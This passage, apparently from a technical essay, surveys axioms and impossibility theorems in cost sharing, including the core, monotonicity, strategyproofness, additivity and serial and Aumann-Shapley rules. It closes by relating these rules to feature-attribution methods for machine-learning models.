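*Constrained welfare egalitarianism in surplus-sharing problems* (Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter, 2020) describes a different method, which gives the surplus to the poorest partners until they catch up with the next poorest, and so on. In the example, the second partner receives the first 7 of the surplus, which brings both partners to 8. They then split the other 11 equally and end up with 13.50 each. The method is path independent but not additive, because the first partner gets nothing until the surplus exceeds 7.

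| Method | Shares of the 18 | Separability | No advantageous reallocation | Additivity | Path independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9, 9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Proportional | 16, 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Average of equal and proportional | 12.50, 5.50 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Proportional to cube roots | 12, 6 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Poorest first | 5.50, 12.50 | yes | no | no | yes |

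The choice between the first two rows depends on what one thinks opportunity costs represent. If they measure each partner's contribution to the venture, it makes sense to reward partners in proportion to them. If the surplus exists only because everyone agreed to take part, each partner's agreement was equally necessary, even that of a partner who could have earned nothing elsewhere, which supports equal sharing. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm called proportional sharing "rightist" and equal sharing "leftist".

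### Stability against monotonicity

An agent who pays 2 for a unit that would cost 1 alone, like the sender of the urban letter, has a reason to leave and arrange a separate supply. A group of agents may have the same reason. To prevent this, a rule can choose a division in the core, where no group pays more than it would cost to serve that group alone. If each agent either takes a service or does without it, and $c(S)$ is the cost of serving group $S$, the core consists of all shares such that

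$$\sum_{i \in N} \varphi_i = c(N) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i \in S} \varphi_i \le c(S) \text{ for every group } S.$$

*Statistical Cost Sharing* (Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii, 2017) illustrates the core with apps that share a phone's battery. If two apps ask for the phone's location at nearly the same time, the phone needs to activate its GPS sensor only once. A division in the core never assigns an app more battery use than it would have caused on its own.

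The core can be empty. In the running example, the agents would pay 8 and 1 alone but 27 together, so they can't cover the bill without someone paying more than their stand-alone cost. But if the cost function is submodular, the core is never empty, because serving the agents in any order and charging each the cost they add gives an allocation in the core.

Monotonicity here concerns changes in cost while demands stay fixed. If the cost of serving one group falls and all other costs stay the same, no member of that group should pay more. Without this axiom, an agent who finds a cheaper way to serve a group may be better off concealing it.

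In 1985 H. Peyton Young proved that with five or more agents, no rule that always picks from the core when the core is non-empty can be monotonic in this sense. In *Core and monotonic allocation methods* (1998), Housman and Clark lowered the number to four and showed that with three agents, infinitely many rules satisfy both conditions.

An example with four agents shows why. Agents 1 and 2 each need a machine by day, and agents 3 and 4 each need one by night. Serving any agent alone costs 2. A day agent and a night agent can share a machine, and serving both costs 3. Two agents who need a machine at the same time can't share, so serving them costs 4. Serving any three agents costs 5, and serving all four costs 6.

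The four agents can form two day-and-night pairs. Each pair pays at most 3 in the core, and the bill is 6, so each pair pays exactly 3. This holds for both ways of matching the agents, so both day agents pay the same amount, $t$, and both night agents pay $3 - t$. Nobody pays more than 2, so $t$ can be anything from 1 to 2.

Now suppose that a supplier offers agents 1, 2 and 3 a group discount that lowers their cost from 5 to 4. The cost of serving all four is still 6. In the new core, the three pay at most 4, so agent 4 must pay 2. Each day agent could share a machine with agent 4 at a joint cost of 3, so each day agent pays at most 1. That leaves 2 for agent 3. The only division in the new core is therefore 1, 1, 2 and 2. Monotonicity requires that the discount not raise agent 3's payment, so agent 3 must already have been paying 2, which means the rule originally chose $t = 1$.

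Suppose instead that agents 1, 3 and 4 receive the discount. By the same reasoning, the new core contains only the division 2, 2, 1 and 1. Agent 1 must already have been paying 2, so the rule must have chosen $t = 2$, which contradicts the value of $t$ required in the first case.

These costs restate the simplest case of a family of examples in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, by Izquierdo and Rafels. Izquierdo and Rafels extend the proof to more agents by adding agents who never affect the cost and therefore pay nothing. They also show that the conflict remains when a rule can select several core divisions instead of one. Monotonicity then requires that after a discount, for each old division there is some new one under which no member of the favoured group pays more, and no rule that selects only core divisions can always meet this requirement.

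*Monotonic core solutions* (Arin 2010) uses the same four-agent example to strengthen the result. Young's proof compared two situations with only one core division each, so a core rule had no choice in either. A weaker requirement is that a rule be monotonic only when the core allows it. In the four-agent example, the core allows it for each discount on its own, provided the rule starts with the right value of $t$. But the two discounts require different values, so no core rule can meet even this weaker requirement.

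The Shapley value, by contrast, satisfies monotonicity. It charges each of the four agents 1.50 at first. After the discount for agents 1, 2 and 3, each of them pays about 1.42 and agent 4 pays 1.75. All three benefit from the discount, but together they pay 4.25 for a service they could buy for 4 on their own.

This conflict depends on the costs not being submodular. Agent 3 adds 1 to the cost of serving agent 1, but 2 if agent 4 already shares agent 1's machine. Arin notes that the Shapley value is both monotonic and in the core for the class of problems that corresponds to submodular costs. For other problems, Izquierdo and Rafels quote the game theorist Michael Maschler's advice that anyone who insists on a single division in the core must accept some undesirable failures of monotonicity, and that anyone who thinks monotonicity is essential should sometimes discard the core.

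Aggregate monotonicity, a less demanding version of monotonicity, requires that nobody pay more when the total bill falls and the cost of every smaller group stays the same. *Aggregate monotonic stable single‐valued solutions for cooperative games* (2012) reports that this version is compatible with picking from the core. The per capita nucleolus, for example, satisfies both. It makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible, measured per member. The ordinary nucleolus, which measures satisfaction for the group as a whole, violates aggregate monotonicity.

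Arin shows that the per capita nucleolus can still lower a player's share when groups containing that player can obtain more. In one six-player example about dividing gains, the total rises from 10 to 12, and the amount that the first five players could obtain without the sixth rises from 4 to 8. Player 1 belongs to both groups, and nobody can obtain anything without player 1, but player 1's share falls from 5 to about 4.10. This drop was not needed to stay in the core, which also contains the division that gives player 1 everything.

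Some economists also question whether aggregate monotonicity is always desirable. In *On (non-) monotonicity of cooperative solutions*, Tauman and Zapechelnyuk (2010) use a four-player example to point to a class of economic settings in which the property is unappealing.

### Covering the cost, serving the right agents and getting honest answers

So far the agents' demands have been known. If a provider has to ask agents how much they value a service before deciding whom to serve, their answers may depend on how the provider will use them. Suppose a service costs 10 whether one agent or two use it. Agent 1 values it at 7 and agent 2 at 4. Serving both creates a surplus of $7 + 4 - 10 = 1$, while serving only one would cost more than that agent values the service.

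Besides budget balance, a provider might want efficiency, which means serving the group of agents that creates the largest surplus, and strategyproofness, which means that no agent can ever gain by misreporting what the service is worth to them. Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, credit Green, Kohlberg and Laffont with proving in 1976 that no mechanism can always achieve all three.

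The example shows why, assuming that charges are never negative and that no honest agent ends up worse off than without the service. Suppose agent 2 reports 4. Efficiency then requires the provider to serve agent 1 if she values the service at more than 6. When she is served, her charge can't depend on her own report, or she would choose whichever report gave her the lowest charge. If the charge were above 6, an honest agent who valued the service at slightly more than 6 would pay more than it was worth to her. If it were below 6, an agent who valued the service at slightly less than 6 could gain by overstating its value. So agent 1 must pay exactly 6. By the same reasoning, agent 2 pays $10 - 7 = 3$. The charges total 9, which leaves the provider short by 1.

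These are the payments of the marginal contribution mechanism. Let $u_i$ be agent $i$'s reported value, and let $w(S)$ be the largest surplus that the provider can create by serving some or all of the agents in group $S$. An agent who gets the service pays

$$u_i - \bigl[w(N) - w(N \setminus \{i\})\bigr].$$

Each agent therefore gains what they add to the total surplus. In the example, removing either agent would leave no surplus, so each gains 1. Moulin and Shenker prove that every efficient and strategyproof mechanism that satisfies the two assumptions gives agents these same gains. When costs are submodular, this mechanism never collects more than the cost, but the deficit can be large. If both agents value the service at 10, neither pays anything and the provider bears the entire cost.

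The mechanism is also vulnerable to collusion. If agent 1 reports 9 instead of 7, her own charge stays at 6, but agent 2's falls from 3 to 1. If both agents report 10, both receive the service for free. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because it only ensures that an agent acting alone can't gain by lying.

If the provider must instead balance the budget, it can start by offering everyone the service at shares that cover the cost. Anyone who values the service at less than their share drops out, and the provider recalculates the shares for those who remain. This continues until everyone left accepts or nobody is left. In the example, equal shares are 5 each. Agent 2 values the service at 4 and drops out. Agent 1 now faces the full cost of 10, so she drops out too. The provider has no deficit, but nobody gets the service and the agents lose a surplus of 1.

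This procedure works with any cross-monotonic cost-sharing rule, meaning one under which an agent's share never rises when more agents take the service. Agents then can't gain from false reports, even by coordinating them. Moulin and Shenker's first theorem also gives the converse for submodular costs. Suppose a mechanism balances the budget, resists misreporting by groups, never charges a negative amount, never makes an honest agent worse off, and guarantees the service to anyone who reports a high enough value. Then it always gives agents the same gains as this procedure does with some cross-monotonic rule.

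The Shapley value is cross-monotonic when costs are submodular, and in the example it gives the equal shares of 5. Their second theorem is that the mechanism based on the Shapley value has a smaller worst-case loss of surplus than any other mechanism based on a cross-monotonic rule.

To check this for two agents and a cost of 10, suppose a rule charges $p$ to agent 1 and $10 - p$ to agent 2 when both take the service, and 10 to an agent who takes it alone. If agent 1's value is just below $p$ and agent 2's is just below 10, agent 1 drops out and then agent 2 does too. The lost surplus is close to $p + 10 - 10 = p$. With the agents' roles swapped, the loss is close to $10 - p$. The larger of the two losses is smallest when $p = 5$.

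With values of 7 and 4, shares of 6 and 4 would have avoided the loss from equal shares, because both agents would have accepted. But a rule that always charged 6 and 4 could lose almost 6 at other values, while equal shares never lose more than 5. The general proof compares such losses for every order in which agents might drop out. The average over all orders is the same for every rule in the class. Under the Shapley value, every loss equals this average, while under any other rule at least one loss is larger. This justifies the Shapley value without relying on fairness, or even on symmetry.

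The smallest worst-case loss can still be large. Suppose ten agents could share the service, which still costs 10 in total, and each agent's value is just below 10 divided by the agent's rank (10, 5, 3.33, 2.50 and so on down to 1). At an equal share of 1, the last agent drops out. The share rises to 1.11, the next agent drops out, and so on until nobody is left. The values add up to about 29.29, so the agents lose a surplus of about 19.29. The marginal contribution mechanism would have served everyone, and its deficit can't exceed the cost of 10. With only two or three agents, however, the worst loss of the Shapley mechanism never exceeds the worst deficit of the marginal contribution mechanism.

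A public authority might be able to cover a deficit, but a group of neighbours building a bicycle path might not. Moulin and Shenker prefer to give up efficiency, because budget-balanced mechanisms resist collusion and let the designer choose among many sharing rules. They also point out that the marginal contribution mechanism can discourage a provider from adopting cheaper technology. Suppose that serving one agent costs 10, serving two costs 14, and both agents value the service highly. Each pays the marginal cost of 4, leaving a deficit of 6. If a better technology lowers the cost of serving both to 10, the marginal cost falls to zero, so nobody pays anything and the deficit rises to 10.

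Their argument is weaker when serving additional agents becomes more expensive. If the agents in the running example must take their whole demand or nothing, the Shapley shares are 17 and 10, compared with stand-alone costs of 8 and 1. Suppose agent 1 values her order at 12 and agent 2 values his at 6. Each would accept only if the other stayed out, so there are two possible outcomes, and the Shapley shares don't determine which one occurs. The mechanisms that still balance the budget and prevent collusion are essentially those that approach agents in a fixed order and charge each one the cost they add. For example, agent 1 is offered her units for 8. Agent 2 is then offered his unit for 19 if she accepts, or for 1 if she declines. Even two identical agents would be treated differently, because one of them would have to come first.

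## Which axiom should give way?

Moulin holds that when an axiom of structural invariance clashes with a requirement of equity or incentives, the structural axiom should be given up first. He mainly has additivity in mind, and he calls the study of non-additive rules a promising direction for research. The rationale is that equity and incentive axioms concern what happens to people, while additivity concerns how somebody writes down a cost.

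Under the ranking, additivity is clearly the axiom to drop when demand monotonicity conflicts with average-cost shares, because additivity is a structural axiom, while demand monotonicity is an incentive axiom and average-cost shares is an equity axiom. The ranking is less helpful when scale invariance conflicts with the upper bound, because scale invariance and additivity are both structural. Friedman and Moulin's serial rule is consistent with the ranking, since it gives up scale invariance and keeps demand monotonicity and the upper bound.

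### Rules that are not additive

Without additivity one can ask for more than scale invariance. Sprumont (1998), in *Ordinal cost sharing*, proposed ordinality, which requires that no increasing change of the measuring scale should alter the shares, even a non-linear one. Formally, let each $f_i$ be a smooth increasing function that maps the non-negative numbers onto themselves. If $x_i = f_i(x_i')$ for every agent and $C'(z) = C(f_1(z_1), \dots, f_n(z_n))$, then

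$$\varphi(x', C') = \varphi(x, C).$$

Scale invariance is the special case where every $f_i$ multiplies by a constant. Non-linear changes also arise in ordinary problems. For example, the size of a satellite dish can be measured by its diameter or its area. *Ordinal proportional cost sharing* (Wang and Zhu, 2002) repeats an example of Sprumont's in which the choice is between distance and travel time. The cost is $t_1 + \sqrt{t_2} + t_1\sqrt{t_2}$ and both demands are 1. The Aumann-Shapley shares are 5/3 and 4/3, but replacing $\sqrt{t_2}$ with a new variable makes them 3/2 each.

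In the running example, suppose the facility records the square of agent 1's quantity, so her 2 units appear as 4. The facility still produces what it did before. The table gives the shares of the cost of 27 under three ways of recording good 1, and includes two non-additive rules explained below.

| Rule | Units | Pairs | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | 17, 10 | 17, 10 | 17, 10 |
| Aumann-Shapley | 18, 9 | 18, 9 | 15.20, 11.80 |
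| Serial (additive version) | 23, 4 | 18, 9 | 22.10, 4.90 |
| Moulin-Shenker | 23, 4 | 23, 4 | 23, 4 |
| Ordinally proportional | 18, 9 | 18, 9 | 18, 9 |

The Shapley-Shubik rule is ordinal because it uses only the costs of serving whole demands. The Aumann-Shapley rule is not ordinal, because it averages marginal costs along the straight line from zero to the demands, and squaring one axis bends that line. Yet it is the only rule that satisfies additivity, dummy, scale invariance and the average-cost property. Since ordinality implies scale invariance, no rule that satisfies additivity and dummy can have both ordinality and the average-cost property.

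The last two rules in the table get around this by letting the path depend on the cost function. Under the Moulin-Shenker rule, all the agents still waiting for part of their order pay at the same rate. If a unit of one good currently costs twice as much as a unit of another, the facility delivers it half as fast:

$$\gamma_i'(t) = \frac{1}{\partial C/\partial z_i\,(\gamma(t))} \quad \text{until agent } i \text{ has } x_i.$$

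The ordinally proportional rule also has each agent pay at a constant rate, but the rates can differ between agents, and the rule sets them so that all the orders finish at the same moment. Writing the length of the process as 1, each agent's share is simply their rate:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t) = \varphi_i, \qquad \gamma(0) = 0,\quad \gamma(1) = x.$$

For homogeneous goods the two rules give serial and average-cost shares respectively. (The usual definitions assume marginal costs bounded away from zero. The cubic just misses this, but a small charge per unit repairs it and barely moves the shares.)

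Without additivity, a rule can satisfy several of the other axioms together. Koster describes the Moulin-Shenker rule as combining scale invariance with demand monotonicity, and since it gives serial shares for homogeneous goods, it also respects the upper bound. The ordinally proportional rule has scale invariance and the average-cost property, and with two agents it is also demand monotone. If agent 1 contributes a fixed fraction of every payment, that fraction produces a path of demands starting from zero, and a larger fraction bends the path towards her good. If she raises her demand, the new list of demands lies on a path where she pays a larger fraction. The total cost hasn't fallen, so her payment doesn't fall either.

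So three of the four axioms can hold together in two different ways. The only remaining conflict among the four is between average-cost shares and the upper bound, and it does not involve additivity.

### What additivity was protecting

The drawback appears as soon as there are two bills. Suppose the cost is $z_1 + z_2 + z_1z_2$ and each agent demands one unit. The bill is 3, and by symmetry each agent pays 1.50. Then agent 1's good starts to need packaging, which costs 1 per unit. If the facility bills the packaging separately, agent 1 pays for it, and the totals are 2.50 for agent 1 and 1.50 for agent 2.

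If the facility puts everything on one bill, the cost function is $2z_1 + z_2 + z_1z_2$. Under the Moulin-Shenker rule, good 2 now arrives twice as fast as good 1. When agent 2 has his whole unit, agent 1 has half of hers, the cost so far is 2.50, and each has paid 1.25. The other half of her unit adds 1.50, which she pays alone. The shares are therefore 2.75 and 1.25, so agent 2 pays 0.25 less because of a merger of accounts that has nothing to do with him. The ordinally proportional rule also changes the shares, but by less, to about 2.52 and 1.48.

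Moulin treats additivity as a matter of description in his ranking, but this example suggests that the description matters to the agents, since agent 2 would lobby for one bill and agent 1 for two. Sun and Sundararajan's second defence of additivity is parsimony. Dividing a cost among agents amounts to replacing a curved function with a linear one, and an additive rule leaves unchanged any part that is already linear. The packaging charge is linear and nobody disputes who caused it, yet on the single bill it changes what agent 2 owes.

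This side also has an argument from incentives. *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation* (Young 1985) considers a firm whose product managers can influence how production works. A method of allocating costs should reward efficiency, so if the marginal cost of a product falls at every level of output, its unit cost in the accounts should fall too. The Moulin-Shenker rule violates this. Suppose the manager of good 1 finds a way to do without the packaging, while the manager of good 2 makes a tiny saving. Good 2 now costs slightly less to produce at every level of output, but its share rises from 1.25 to nearly 1.50.

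Every additive rule with dummy passes this test for cost shares, because each good's share consists of its own marginal costs along paths that don't depend on the cost function. Young proved that only Aumann-Shapley pricing meets both this requirement and a symmetry condition on prices. A requirement about incentives can therefore lead to additivity, or something close to it. Anyone who drops additivity on Moulin's grounds should first check that nobody in the organisation is in the position of Young's managers.

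The non-additive rules have other drawbacks. Their paths depend on the cost function, which makes them harder to compute, and a suitable path may not exist. Sprumont defined the ordinally proportional rule for two agents. Wang and Zhu extended it to any number, but their proof requires marginal costs between two positive bounds and second derivatives that are small compared with those bounds and the largest demand. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary; the cost $t_1^2 + t_2^3$ at demands of 1 and 1 violates them, yet the construction still works. It fails for three agents when the cost is $t_1 + t_2$, because the third agent's marginal cost is zero and no rescaling can make it positive. Giving that agent a tiny cost per unit approximates this case, and Wang and Zhu conjecture that some such approximation always exists.

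Some conflicts remain even without additivity. Under what Sprumont called the serial principle, a natural form of the serial idea for different goods, if one agent pays less than another, a further increase in the other's demand should not affect the first agent's share. The Moulin-Shenker rule satisfies this principle. But Téjédo and Truchon show that when each agent orders several goods, the principle is incompatible with charging equal demands equally, and their result does not depend on additivity.

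For the Moulin-Shenker rule, Koster replaces additivity with self-consistency, which allows a problem to be divided into stages of production but not into separate bills. In the first stage, the agents receive portions of their orders for which they would all pay the same. The rest is treated as a new problem, and the two sets of shares are added together. In the packaging example, the first stage gives agent 1 half a unit and agent 2 a whole unit, and each pays 1.25. The second stage covers her remaining half. With scale invariance and some regularity conditions, self-consistency leaves only this rule.

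### Kolpin's theorem

Kolpin's 1996 theorem rules out only additive extensions of the serial rule that are also scale invariant. Friedman and Moulin's serial rule for different goods is additive but not scale invariant, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

A small case is enough to show the clash. Take demands of 2 and 1, and let $a$, $p$ and $b$ be agent 1's shares of the costs $z_1^2$, $2z_1z_2$ and $z_2^2$. An additive rule makes her share of $(\lambda z_1 + z_2)^2$ equal to $\lambda^2 a + \lambda p + b$. By scale invariance, that must also be her share of the square of total demand when she demands $2\lambda$ units and agent 2 demands 1. If she demands 1, 2 or 4 units, the bill is 4, 9 or 25, and the serial rule charges her 2, 7 or 23. So

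$$\tfrac14 a + \tfrac12 p + b = 2, \qquad a + p + b = 7, \qquad 4a + 2p + b = 23.$$

The only solution is $a = 4$, $p = 4$ and $b = -1$. Agent 1 would have to receive 1 instead of paying, but cost shares can't be negative.

Friedman and Moulin's rule sets the three shares at 4, 3 and 0, which satisfies the middle equation. It need not satisfy the others, because they describe problems with different demands, and without scale invariance the rule can divide the three pieces differently in those problems. Under the theorem, anyone who wants to extend serial sharing must therefore choose between consistent accounts and shares that do not depend on the choice of units.

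### Restricting the cost functions

The impossibility theorems require each axiom to hold for every cost function. A waterworks or a computer network has one cost function, perhaps fairly well-behaved, so a rule that violates an axiom only for unusual cost functions may be good enough.

Sun and Sundararajan report a result of this kind by Redekop (1996), that the Aumann-Shapley rule is demand monotone when every marginal cost rises with every demand. They call such cost functions convex, but Redekop's condition neither implies convexity nor follows from it. The cost $z_1z_2$ meets the condition but isn't convex, since it is 0 at $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ but 1 halfway between them. The cost $\sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2}$ is convex but fails the condition, since the marginal cost of each good falls as demand for the other rises.

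The difference between the two conditions doesn't matter for demand monotonicity, because both guarantee that the marginal cost of a good doesn't fall as its own quantity rises, and that is enough. At each point on the straight line from zero to the final demands, every agent has received the same fraction of their order. If agent 1 raises her demand, she has more of her own good at each point, and the others have what they had before. The price of her good therefore doesn't fall, and she buys more units at a price at least as high. The dance class in which a club paid less for sending more people doesn't meet this weaker condition, because after a certain point an extra person adds nothing to the cost.

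With costs like the cubic, the Aumann-Shapley rule satisfies all four axioms except the upper bound. With falling marginal costs, the upper bound holds but demand monotonicity can fail. Many real facilities have a large set-up cost and later become congested, so their marginal cost falls and then rises, and neither restriction on costs applies to them.

A scale-invariant serial rule is still impossible if we require that marginal costs never fall. The argument above used only the costs $z_1^2$, $2z_1z_2$ and $z_2^2$ and their combinations, which all meet this requirement.

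Under a narrower restriction, the Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik rules agree, so there is no need to choose between them. Sun and Sundararajan proved that this happens exactly when the function is the sum of a multilinear part and a separable part. A multilinear function is a sum of products in which no variable has a power above one, such as $z_1z_2 + 5z_1z_2z_3$.

One direction is easy to check. Both rules charge each agent their own part of a separable cost. The Shapley-Shubik rule splits a product of powers of demands equally, and the Aumann-Shapley rule splits it in proportion to the exponents, so they agree when every exponent is one.

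The square of total demand belongs to this class, because

$$(z_1 + z_2)^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2 + 2z_1z_2.$$

When the demands are 2 and 1, the bill is 9. Under both rules, agent 1 pays its own term of 4, agent 2 pays its own term of 1, and they split the mixed term of 4 equally, so they pay 6 and 3. The serial rule charges them 7 and 2. The cube lies outside the class because it contains the terms $3z_1^2z_2$ and $3z_1z_2^2$, which account for the whole difference between 17 and 18 in the running example.

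The other direction of the theorem does not fully carry over to cost sharing. Sun and Sundararajan's proof requires that a change in a function can run between any two lists of values, but cost-sharing problems always start from zero demand. With that starting point, the rules can also agree on other functions. For example, both split $z_1^2z_2^2$ equally, although it is neither multilinear nor separable. They differ on this function only when the change starts from a point other than zero. If the quantities rise from $(1,0)$ to $(2,1)$, the Shapley-Shubik method divides the increase of 4 into 1.50 and 2.50, and the Aumann-Shapley method divides it into about 1.17 and 2.83.

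On their class, Sun and Sundararajan also need fewer axioms to uniquely determine the common method. Additivity, dummy, symmetry, a sign condition, and invariance to changes of unit and zero point are enough without the average-cost property. They count this as an advantage because that property restricts a rule only when the goods are homogeneous.

Even when the two rules agree, they can charge a small user more than his cap. If the demands are 9 and 1 and the cost is the square of total demand, the bill is 100. Both rules charge agent 2, who demands 1, a share of 10, but his cap is $2^2 = 4$.

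Whether a restriction is legitimate depends on when people choose the rule. Sun and Sundararajan assume that people already know the cost function by then, and note that a theorem about all functions may not single out a method for that particular one. For example, Redekop shows that when marginal costs rise, the axioms that normally leave only the Shapley-Shubik rule also allow the Aumann-Shapley rule. But a cooperative writing its statutes doesn't know the cost function of a plant it may buy in ten years, and by the time it buys the plant, each member will know which rule suits them.

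### Letting the setting decide

A third approach is to accept the theorems and ask which axiom's failure would do harm in the case at hand. Households that share an electricity supply all consume kilowatt-hours, so the additive serial rule's dependence on units does them no harm, and they can have additivity, demand monotonicity and the upper bound together. When departments share a building and one needs floor space while another needs cooling, the rule gives too much power to whoever picks the units.

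The choice among incentive axioms also depends on what users can fake. If users can easily throw away units they don't need, demand monotonicity matters, and the Aumann-Shapley rule is safe only where a user's marginal cost doesn't fall as that user's demand grows.

Other users might split their demand by posing as several people, or merge their demands by posing as one. Under the serial rule, agent 1 in the running example saves money if a friend orders one of her units. Under the Shapley-Shubik rule, merging can save money. If three users want one unit each, two of them owe 18 between them, but only 17 if they order as one. The Aumann-Shapley rule charges 18 either way. Bahel and Trudeau (2013), in *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation*, report Sprumont's 2005 theorem that, for whole-number demands, the Aumann-Shapley rule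 is the only additive rule with dummy that is immune to splitting and merging.

If side payments are possible, a rule is immune to splitting only if splitting changes nobody's share, including the shares of users who don't split. In one of Bahel and Trudeau's examples, a user pays 4 whether or not he splits in two, but his splitting reduces a second user's share from 2 to 1. She could offer him part of that saving to split.

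So the Aumann-Shapley rule suits an organisation that can't verify identities, but one that can't verify whether people use what they order has a reason to avoid it. The exception is when a user's marginal cost never falls as that user's demand grows. The rule then prevents both kinds of manipulation, and the remaining objection is that it exposes small users to the costs of large ones.

Bahel and Trudeau show that the uniqueness result is sensitive to the setting. In their model, the cost depends on who cooperates as well as on who orders. For example, a country might demand no gas itself but make deliveries to others cheaper by letting a pipeline cross its territory. It makes sense to pay that country, so cost shares can be negative. When agents can contribute in this way, infinitely many rules are immune to splitting and merging. One extreme is a version of the Aumann-Shapley rule that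 never rewards cooperation, so the transit country gets nothing. When costs depend only on total demand and the number of cooperating agents, the other extreme is a version that gives the largest rewards any of these rules allow.

The freedom disappears if agents can also hide or sabotage their technology. A user could split an order between two names and understate the technology of one, so that the other appears to bring an improvement and is rewarded for it. Among the rules that Bahel and Trudeau consider, only the version that pays nothing for cooperation prevents both kinds of manipulation. A planner who wants to reward the transit country without encouraging this manipulation must be able to monitor production.

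## How does explaining a model's output become a cost-sharing problem?

Feature attribution divides a machine-learning model's output for one input among the input's features, such as the pixels of an image or the entries on a loan application. A doctor might use it to see which part of a scan led a model to its diagnosis.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, represent the model by a function $f$ of $n$ features. They compare the input $x$ with a second input $x'$, the baseline, and give each feature $i$ a number $a_i$, its attribution. Under completeness, the attributions add up to the difference in output:

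$$\sum_{i=1}^n a_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

The baseline stands for the absence of the features. When people blame an event on a cause, they usually compare it with what would have happened without that cause, but an image model needs a value for every pixel, so we can't just leave one out. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for image models. They also advise using a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the attributions divide up almost the whole output.

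A model's slope at the input can miss the entire change in its output. Suppose a model with one feature, $z$, outputs $z$ up to $z = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. The slope at 2 is zero, so a method based on that slope gives the only feature no credit. An attribution that accounts for the whole change has to use what the model does somewhere between the baseline and the input, and the paths of cost-sharing theory specify which points between them to use.

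### The dictionary

| Cost sharing | Feature attribution |
|---|---|
| Cost function $C$ | Model $f$ |
| Agent | Feature |
| Zero demand | Baseline value $x'_i$ |
| Demand | Change from the baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ |
| Cost share | Attribution |
| Budget balance | Completeness |

In the running example, the model outputs the cube of the sum of two features, the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input is $(2,1)$, so the output of 27 corresponds to the bill.

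Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to have the same attributions, even if their internal wiring differs. Cost sharing has no name for this axiom because it is built into the model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show how a method can violate it by dividing credit layer by layer. Suppose a network multiplies three features, all equal to 1, and the baseline is zero. If it multiplies the first two features and then multiplies the result by the third, splitting the credit equally at each stage gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it starts with the last two, the split is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Applying the Shapley value to the function as a whole gives each feature 1/3.

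The correspondence is imperfect because a model's output can fall when a feature rises, whereas a cost never falls when a demand rises. Attributions can therefore be negative, and completeness requires at least one negative attribution whenever the model's output is lower at the input than at the baseline.

Attribution also starts from a baseline $x'$ that need not be zero, while cost sharing always starts from zero. Sun and Sundararajan warn against dividing $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ separately, each as a cost that starts from zero, and subtracting the shares, because the result depends on what the model does between zero and the baseline. For example, suppose the model is $z_1z_2$ and the features change from $(1,1)$ to $(2,1)$. Dividing the two outputs separately gives shares of 1 and 1 for the output of 2, and 1/2 and 1/2 for the output of 1. The differences are 1/2 and 1/2, so the second feature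 gets half the credit although it hasn't changed.

### The two methods

Integrated Gradients moves all the features from the baseline to the input along a straight line, and credits each feature with its marginal effect on the way:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

With the baseline at zero, this is the Aumann-Shapley formula. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral by computing the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. The method needs gradients, so it doesn't apply to models built from decision trees. It can also fail for networks with kinks. If the model is $\max(z_1,z_2)$ and both features rise from 0 to 1, the line runs along the kink and the formula is undefined.

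Baseline Shapley switches the features one at a time from their baseline values to their input values, and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when the features in group $S$ have their input values and the rest have their baseline values. Then

$$a_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Baseline Shapley is the Shapley-Shubik formula when the baseline is zero. It uses only the model's outputs, so it works for any model. In the running example, Integrated Gradients gives 18 and 9, and Baseline Shapley gives 17 and 10.

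### Turning any model into two cost functions

Sundararajan and Najmi use two axioms to convert every attribution problem into a pair of cost-sharing problems. They need this conversion to apply cost-sharing theorems to attribution, because it isn't enough that the formulas match when the baseline is zero. The first axiom, linearity, extends additivity to subtracting functions and multiplying them by constants. The second, affine scale invariance, extends scale invariance to changes of zero point as well as unit, so a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.

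To see the steps, suppose a bank scores loan applicants by the cube of their savings minus their debts:

$$f(z_1, z_2) = (z_1 - z_2)^3.$$

The first applicant has savings of 3 and no debts, and the baseline is savings of 1 and debts of 1. Her score is 27, compared with 0 at the baseline. We can replace each feature with its distance from the baseline in the direction of the input, so that $y_1 = z_1 - 1$ and $y_2 = 1 - z_2$. The baseline becomes $(0,0)$, the input becomes $(2,1)$, and the model becomes $(y_1+y_2)^3$, which is the running example. By affine scale invariance, the attributions don't change. Her lower debts therefore get 9 of the 27 points under Integrated Gradients and 10 under Baseline Shapley.

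The flip multiplies a feature by $-1$, whereas scale invariance in cost sharing covers only positive factors. This is a further assumption, but a mild one, since it shouldn't matter whether the bank records a debt as 1 or as a balance of $-1$. (The published proof decides whether to flip a feature by checking if its input value is negative. It should check if the input value is below the baseline, as it is for this applicant's debts.)

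**Writing the model as a difference.** After the first step the output may still fall as a feature rises. The second applicant has savings of 2 and debts of 1, and this time the baseline is zero for both. The score is 1, and a rise in debts lowers it. Between the baseline and the input, the score falls by at most 12 for each unit of debt. Adding 12 per unit to both features therefore gives a function that never falls in this range:

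$$g(y) = (y_1 - y_2)^3 + 12y_1 + 12y_2, \qquad h(y) = 12y_1 + 12y_2.$$

Both $g$ and $h$ are cost functions, and $f = g - h$. By linearity, the attributions for $f$ are the cost shares for $g$ minus the cost shares for $h$.

| Method | Shares of $g$ (37) | Shares of $h$ (36) | Attributions for $f$ (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 26, 11 | 24, 12 | 2, −1 |
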